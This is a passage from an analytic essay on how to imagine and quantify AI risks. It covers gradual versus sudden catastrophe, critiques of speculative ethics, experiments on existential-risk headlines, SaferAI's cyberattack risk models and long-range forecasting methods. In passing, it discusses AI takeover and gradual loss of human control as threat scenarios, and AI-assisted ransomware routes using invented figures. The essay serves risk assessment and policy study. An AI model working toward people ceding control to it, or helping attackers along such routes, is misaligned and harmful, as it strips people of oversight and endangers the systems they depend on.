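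Her example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

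A hypothetical example shows why the earlier years matter. Suppose a healthy society would collapse only after a severe shock, which has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, while a weakened society would also collapse after smaller shocks, which raises its annual risk of collapse to 5%. Over ten years, the chance of collapse is about 1% for the healthy society and 40% for the weakened one. Most of the danger comes from the weakening, even though people would remember the attack. In a tabletop exercise that began with the blackout, officials would learn to restore power and look for the culprit, but they would skip the years in which they could have made the blackout survivable.

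The distinction also affects which institutions people think they need. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share warnings, as financial regulators do. Officials who have rehearsed only sudden takeovers may see little need for such a network.

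It is less clear that gradual damage could end in permanent ruin. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. That crisis did spread quickly, but societies recovered from it. The 2040 scenario cannot show whether the damage would be permanent, because its author chose the ending.

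A good plot needs a struggle whose outcome the characters can affect, and neither instant extinction nor forty years of slow decline provides one. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom asking when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Kasirzadeh's account of gradual harm ends with a spectacular attack, and her definition requires a trigger of that kind. If people slowly handed over decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back, and no crisis ever came, the result would not fit well under either sudden catastrophe or gradual harm as she defines it.

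Fröhling and colleagues offer a psychological reason why slow, widespread harms are hard to imagine. According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about events that are distant in time or place, uncertain, or unlikely to affect people like them. Slow, society-wide harms often have all these features. Their experiment did not test this explanation, but the explanation suggests an easy remedy. A facilitator could ask a group to describe one person's working day at five-year intervals, perhaps that of a loan officer who increasingly approves whatever the software recommends.

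### Nordmann's "if and then"

Some critics think the problem is too much imagination. In *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement that open with a remote possibility and then treat it as settled. In one of his examples, a workshop report noted that paralysed patients could send 40 bits of information a minute to a computer through brain implants, up from 2 bits in 2002. The report suggested that if progress continued at a similar rate, they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Other people were already discussing whether the law should protect thoughts from machines that read them. They took such machines for granted, although nobody had shown that a device for spelling out letters would lead to one that reads thoughts.

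Nordmann's second complaint is that ethical concern is limited, so imagined problems draw it away from real ones. While ethicists debated mind-reading, doctors were already using electrodes deep in the brain to treat tremors and depression, with disturbing effects on some patients' moods. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) adds the example of remote patient monitoring, which had received little attention even though it was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors. The paper also observes that nanotechnology's most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical debate, since philosophers who discuss a technology's dangers make its power more believable. An AI company could gain in the same way by warning that its products may become dangerously powerful, though the warning might also be true.

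Nordmann accepts some kinds of speculation. Nordmann thinks philosophers can learn something by asking whether people would choose different bodies, as long as nobody has to believe the choice is coming. Nordmann's model for practical debate is climate change, where people first checked that the warming was real and then discussed what to do.

Nordmann and Rip quote the editors of a book on nanoethics, who think that even remote possibilities deserve attention if they would be disruptive enough, because needless worry does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that time spent on one problem cannot be spent on another. Both arguments are sound, and which should prevail depends on how likely and how severe each problem is, and on whether anyone can usefully work on it yet. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* also defends speculation, on the grounds that it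 can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook.

But people can't tell which futures are credible without examining some that may not be, and Nordmann's own choices show how easily they can misjudge them. One of his examples of an "incredible" future came from Bostrom, who had argued in 2006 that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years. Bostrom's request now looks modest, even if the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are several years too early. Nordmann had asked for evidence before debate, which is reasonable for most technologies, but for AI it would have delayed preparation until the technology was far advanced.

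Critics now make the same complaint about AI. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), Britain's House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

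### Do frightening headlines distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

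Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. With 69 hypotheses registered in advance, some results would appear statistically significant by chance. The last column shows which remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this.

| Judgement | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
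|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
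| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. The only result that supports the critics, the fall of 0.42 in the second study, did not recur in the larger third study. In every group in the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

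This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence against Nordmann, who was writing about limited attention, because participants could rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them, as a regulator with limited staff must. To test whether existential risk displaces other concerns among policymakers, researchers could ask officials to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of harm, or study how parliamentary time and research grants changed after existential risk became prominent.

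Five headlines are also much less material than a two-hour film or a long narrative scenario. Earlier experiments found that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, so a vivid story might well have a larger effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim with ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, so their main analysis doesn't show whether the headlines changed what people wanted governments to do. They did also ask about petitions and AI policies in some of the studies.

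Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) focus more on getting people to act. The team, which includes people from a foundation, a communications agency and the Centre for Future Generations, argues that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. They report that people become more concerned when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, which fits the higher ratings that Hoes and Gilardi's participants gave to immediate harms. But if campaigners choose stories by audience response, the public will hear most about the risks that move people, which may not be the greatest ones.

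### Who takes part

Sponsors and organisers can influence an exercise without telling anyone what to conclude. An AI company may prefer a scenario in which only a careful leading developer can prevent disaster, while a defence ministry may prefer one with a foreign enemy. Chubb and colleagues argue that the people who control the dominant AI stories often gain from them, and mention Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk as possible examples. Such an interest is a reason to ask which alternatives the organisers considered and dropped, though it does not make a scenario wrong.

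Participants' circumstances also affect which risks an exercise misses. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the debate over existential versus immediate risks mostly reflects the concerns of wealthy countries. It points to Kenya, where misinformation was already a serious problem before today's language models. Workshop participants in London might classify the collapse of trust in elections as a future risk, when participants in Nairobi might discuss it from experience.

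There is some evidence that different participants imagine different things. Sanchez and colleagues describe a study by Harrington and Dillahunt in which students designed technologies for an ideal future. All of their futures contained some form of racism, because the students struggled to picture technology in a world without it. A group that had never experienced racism might have left it out, though the study had no such group for comparison. In Fröhling and colleagues' experiment, laypeople working without AI listed more risks than experts for the griefbot but fewer for the chatbot companion, so the results don't support a general rule that either group finds more.

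Participants who differ in some ways may be alike in others. Chubb and colleagues' 25 interviewees came from many disciplines, and 16 did not identify as male, but all were academics. Random selection may also miss people affected by a particular harm. If 5% of adults have lost a welfare payment because of an automated decision, a workshop of 15 randomly chosen adults has only a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of including at least one of them. An organiser who wants to hear about that harm should invite people who have suffered it.

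It would also help to invite participants earlier. Those who arrive after the organisers have chosen the product, the year and the crisis can add risks to that scenario, but they have little chance to point out that a different scenario would have been more useful.

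## Can scenarios be turned into usable probabilities?

Choosing which scenarios deserve attention requires some idea of how likely each one is. One way to get this is to build a risk model, in which analysts set out the steps that could lead to a harm, then estimate a probability or quantity for each step. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe this as combining scenario building and risk estimation, which people often do separately.

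Nuclear regulators took up the approach in 1975, when an American study estimated the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking it into smaller failures. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, by the research organisation SaferAI, the estimates drew intense criticism and the regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had also found that most of the danger came from seemingly minor events rather than the spectacular failures regulators worried about. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with such minor events. A risk model can therefore be useful even when people have good reason to doubt its overall estimate.

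### Two routes to one harm

Suppose criminals want to shut down a hospital's computers for a week. They could steal an employee's password or tamper with an update from a software supplier. The figures below are invented and cover one year. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps on that route have succeeded.

| Stage | Stolen password | Tampered update |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a foothold | An employee gives away a password: 50% | The criminals break into the supplier: 25% |
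| Reaching the main servers | They get from the employee's account to the servers: 40% | The hospital installs the update: 80% |
| Lasting damage | The backups fail: 50% | The backups fail: 50% |
| Whole route | 10% | 10% |

Multiplying down each column gives the chance of the whole route. Simply adding the two routes would count the years in which both succeed twice, so the analyst subtracts the overlap. For independent routes A and B:

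P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) = 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.19

These routes aren't quite independent, because the hospital has only one set of backups. The criminals reach the servers by at least one route 36% of the time (0.20 + 0.20 − 0.04), and the backups fail in half of those cases, so the correct total is 18%.

Other shared causes can matter more. Suppose the criminals have a 50% chance of obtaining an AI system that is good at hacking. With it, they get a password 80% of the time and, once they have one, reach the servers 70% of the time. Without it, the figures are 20% and 10%. The averages are still 50% and 40%, so an analyst who multiplies them will again conclude that the criminals reach the servers this way 20% of the time. The correct figure is 29%, the average of 0.8 × 0.7 and 0.2 × 0.1. Criminals who have stolen a password probably have the AI system, so their chance of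 reaching the servers is 58%, not 40%.

A shared cause also makes separate routes succeed or fail together, which reduces the chance that at least one works. If the AI system raises the chance of breaking into the supplier from 10% to 40%, the chance that at least one route works is about 20% overall. It is 35% if the criminals get the system and 5% if they don't. The hospital would probably learn more from those two figures than from their average.

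Wide uncertainty also changes the total, especially when analysts multiply quantities such as the number of attackers and the cost of each attack, which can be far higher than a best guess but can't fall below zero. Suppose an expert thinks a quantity is most likely 2 but could be as low as 1 or as high as 27. A common formula for the mean, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, gives 6. If three independent quantities all have this range, multiplying the best guesses gives 8, while multiplying the means gives 216. Analysts therefore often use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the result could vary.

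### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine quantitative models of cyberattacks that misuse AI, built for SaferAI and ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates annual damage from the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much a successful one costs. The steps of an attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' goals, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines.

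The team first estimated every figure for a world without useful AI, drawing on police, industry and media reports. It then asked how the figures would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited answered this for one model, which covered a ransomware attack on a small company. Each gave about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and revised them. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

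Human and simulated experts both estimated values for the ransomware model. Their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Some human answers were also odd. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was.

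In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI apparently reduced it. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, with fewer extremely costly cases. As in the example with a mean of 6, removing the high values lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the reduction is an artefact of the narrower ranges.

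The models may be more useful for finding the steps at which attackers fail. In the model that human experts estimated, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining extra access rights than moving between machines. With the AI of late 2025, moving between machines became the harder step. A company could use this to choose which defence to strengthen, even if the estimate of total damage were badly wrong. However, the ordering depends on the same nine people's judgement.

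SaferAI had not checked the models against real incidents when it published its account, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models also hold defences constant, and AI systems have become far more capable since October 2025.

### Long chains and missing routes

A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued in the comments that it would be more accurate for experts to estimate the total damage directly than to estimate dozens of steps. When attacks become profitable, more people attempt them, and when losses grow, companies spend more on defence. Experts can account for both effects when they estimate the total, but SaferAI's models treat the main quantities as independent.

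SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked about the total may be imagining quite different attacks. The reader answered that if experts agree about the steps but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers' choice of model hides that disagreement. This is a strong objection to trusting the total, but it doesn't affect SaferAI's other reason for using steps, finding out where the risk comes from. SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to check and adjust the step-by-step ones, but has not had the time or money.

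The comparison would be most valuable for long chains. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that added details make a prediction less likely, but he also named an opposite mistake, the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a reassuringly small number.

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's stages can give too low an estimate for three reasons. First, people may forget that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. If six stages each have a 50% chance, multiplying gives 1.6%. But if a shared cause makes every stage either 90% or 10% likely, with equal chances of each, each stage still has a 50% chance on average, and the chance of completing all six is about 27%. Second, people may avoid probabilities close to 100%. Ten stages at 97% have a 74% chance of all happening, but someone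 who cautiously writes 85% for each will get 20%. Third, the event might happen by a route that nobody included.

A long chain can also give too high an answer. People may overestimate each step of a gripping story, and early success sometimes makes later success less likely, for example when a first attack alerts the defenders. If a chain gives 2% and the same expert's direct estimate is 20%, at least one of the figures is wrong, and the expert will probably learn more from looking for the reason than from either figure.

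*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 specialists, many of whom worried that risk models leave out ways AI could cause harm. They suggested that many current models cover only a fraction of these and so amount to lower bounds on the risk. This is true only if the estimates for the routes they do include aren't too high. A regulator deciding whether a product is safe enough to release needs to know how bad the risk could be, which a lower bound doesn't show.

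Choosing between safeguards requires less precision than estimating the total risk. In the hospital example, halving the chance that the backups fail halves the total risk, however likely the criminals are to reach the servers. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions and checking whether they give the same ranking of safeguards. A consistent ranking would be useful even if the models' totals differed widely, but models that share a mistaken assumption could all produce the same wrong ranking.

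### Broader coverage with weaker evidence

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to find more of the missing routes to harm by starting from the AI system instead of a few familiar attacks. Assessors go through a list of the system's abilities, specialist knowledge, tools and connections to the outside world, and ask what harm each could enable. They then work backwards from areas of life that AI could damage to the features that would make the damage possible. They record their estimates and reasons in a workbook, which combines the results into a report card.

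The assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, often spanning a factor of ten, instead of exact figures. This avoids false precision when there is little evidence, but the uncertainty grows quickly when a scenario has several steps. If three steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three is somewhere between one in a million and one in a thousand. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this loss of precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The estimates still come from whoever fills in the workbook, who may work for the company that built the system.

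Others have tried to extend SaferAI's approach to biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that the approach transfers poorly, because cyber estimates can draw on records of breaches, whereas estimates for a biological attack rest on expert opinion that nobody can test against outcomes. This slightly overstates the advantage of the cyber models, since attackers rarely publicise their failures and SaferAI had not yet compared its estimates with real incidents, though such a comparison is at least possible for ransomware.

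Asking many experts for totals doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, within five years if current trends continued. With exactly a 10% chance for each of the 18, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent and 10% if they all described the same disaster. The experts may believe something in between, or dividing AI risk into 24 parts may have inflated their answers, as the unpacking effect would predict. Asking the same experts for the chance of any AI catastrophe would help show which.

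### Whether to use numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. There are no base rates or relevant track records, and AI experts and skilled forecasters still disagreed after the existential-risk tournament. A government relying on these estimates could therefore adopt different policies depending on whom it asked.

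Some scenario planners object to assigning probabilities to scenarios under deep uncertainty, even when the stakes are lower. If they label one scenario 60% likely, managers may plan for it and ignore the others, which defeats the purpose of having several.

But people who refuse to state a probability still have to make decisions that depend on one. If a $10 million safeguard would certainly prevent a $1 billion loss, it is worth buying, on average, when the chance of the loss is above 1%. A planner doesn't need to know whether that chance is 3% or 30%, only that it exceeds 1%. If reasonable estimates fall on both sides of 1%, the model can't determine whether the safeguard is worth buying, and the planner has a good reason to look for one that is cheaper or easier to reverse. Many of the hardest decisions about AI probably involve this kind of uncertainty, which makes Narayanan and Kapoor's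 objection stronger for extinction than for ransomware.

Researchers have looked for ways to reward good judgement without waiting for a catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters try to predict one another's answers. This gives them immediate feedback and a reason to think carefully. But it measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a group that shares a blind spot would score well.

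### Forecasts scored 25 years later

There is a little evidence about how far ahead such judgements are informative. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other well-informed people to estimate the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked them to forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in 2022 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using a version of the Brier score in which lower scores are better and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

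| Topic | Measure | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| | Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Borders | Average Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| | Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 24% | 27% |

Specialists on nuclear weapons made clearly better forecasts than other people, but specialists on borders did not. Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Even over 25 years, the nuclear specialists easily beat a rule that gave every country the true overall rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. They therefore had some idea of which countries were likely to change.

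Tetlock and colleagues make only modest claims about these results. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects with fairly well-understood causes, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. The findings may carry over to slow-changing features of AI, such as which countries can manufacture the most advanced chips. They offer much less support for a 25-year forecast of AI capabilities.

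The forecasters also tended to increase their estimates too little as the period grew longer. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Someone who says 20% either expects the danger to fall or hasn't fully considered the extra time. Asking for estimates over several periods at once makes this easy to check.

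In 1997 the participants also forecast nuclear war. The nuclear weapons specialists gave it an 11% chance by 2022, compared with 18% from the others. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war by 2007, they would have scored worse. One outcome can't show which group judged the danger correctly, and the same will be true of forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

### Nearer questions about distant risks

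Forecasters can get feedback sooner by predicting earlier events that bear on a distant one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the most informative of these events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person to name reasonably likely events that would greatly change that estimate, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

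To be useful, a question needs a fair chance of changing someone's estimate by a large amount. Suppose someone gives extinction a 4% chance. Event A has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 13%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate should fall to 3%, because 0.1 × 13% + 0.9 × 3% = 4%. The average change is 1.8 percentage points. Event B would raise the estimate to 40% but has only a 1% chance of happening, so the average change is about 0.7 points. McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate measure based on the same idea.

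They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. For questions with answers due by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the new questions was whether AI systems would do something like preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

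The comparison involved only eight forecasters, and the popular questions were not designed to be informative about extinction. The scores also measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they do once the answers are known. The top-rated question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would respond ineffectively. A yes would be informative, but it would come too late to protect many of the people a warning was meant to help.

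People who disagree about AI risk would also change their minds over different questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics said they would be swayed mainly by lethal technologies or demonstrations of harmful AI, while people already concerned about AI cared more about progress in making it follow human intentions. A government that tracks only one group's questions might get an answer that doesn't sway the other group.

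*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock 2021, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020) proposes using forecasts to track a set of scenarios. Planners write several contrasting futures, attach near-term questions to each, and ask forecasters to estimate probabilities and update them as events unfold. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios would suit this well, because each of their nine parameters already has a stated threshold. Convergence Analysis sees a similar division of labour. Because a plan will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, planners can identify which differences between scenarios matter, and forecasters can estimate how likely those are.

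Suppose a ministry considers two scenarios equally likely, one in which governments cooperate on AI and one in which they race. It thinks a binding treaty on AI testing by 2028 has a 60% chance in the first and a 20% chance in the second. If governments sign one by then, the probability of the cooperative scenario rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. If the treaty were equally likely in both scenarios, signing it would not change their probabilities, however important it was. The early predictions in *AI 2027* have the same weakness as evidence for its ending.

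RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have developed a similar five-step process, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, which brings together subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. They tried it by asking how AI would change once companies released agents as desktop products. The process prioritizes influences that are both important and uncertain, for much the same reason that McCaslin and colleagues looked for events that were both informative and reasonably likely.

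A hybrid of this kind can still mislead planners if the real future isn't among their scenarios. The ministry reached its 75% by assuming that governments will either cooperate or race, but they might sign the treaty and then ignore it. The ministry would still divide 100% between its two original scenarios, and would become more confident in cooperation just as cooperation was failing. Planners can guard against this by reserving some probability for "none of these" and writing a new scenario when events fit the existing ones poorly.
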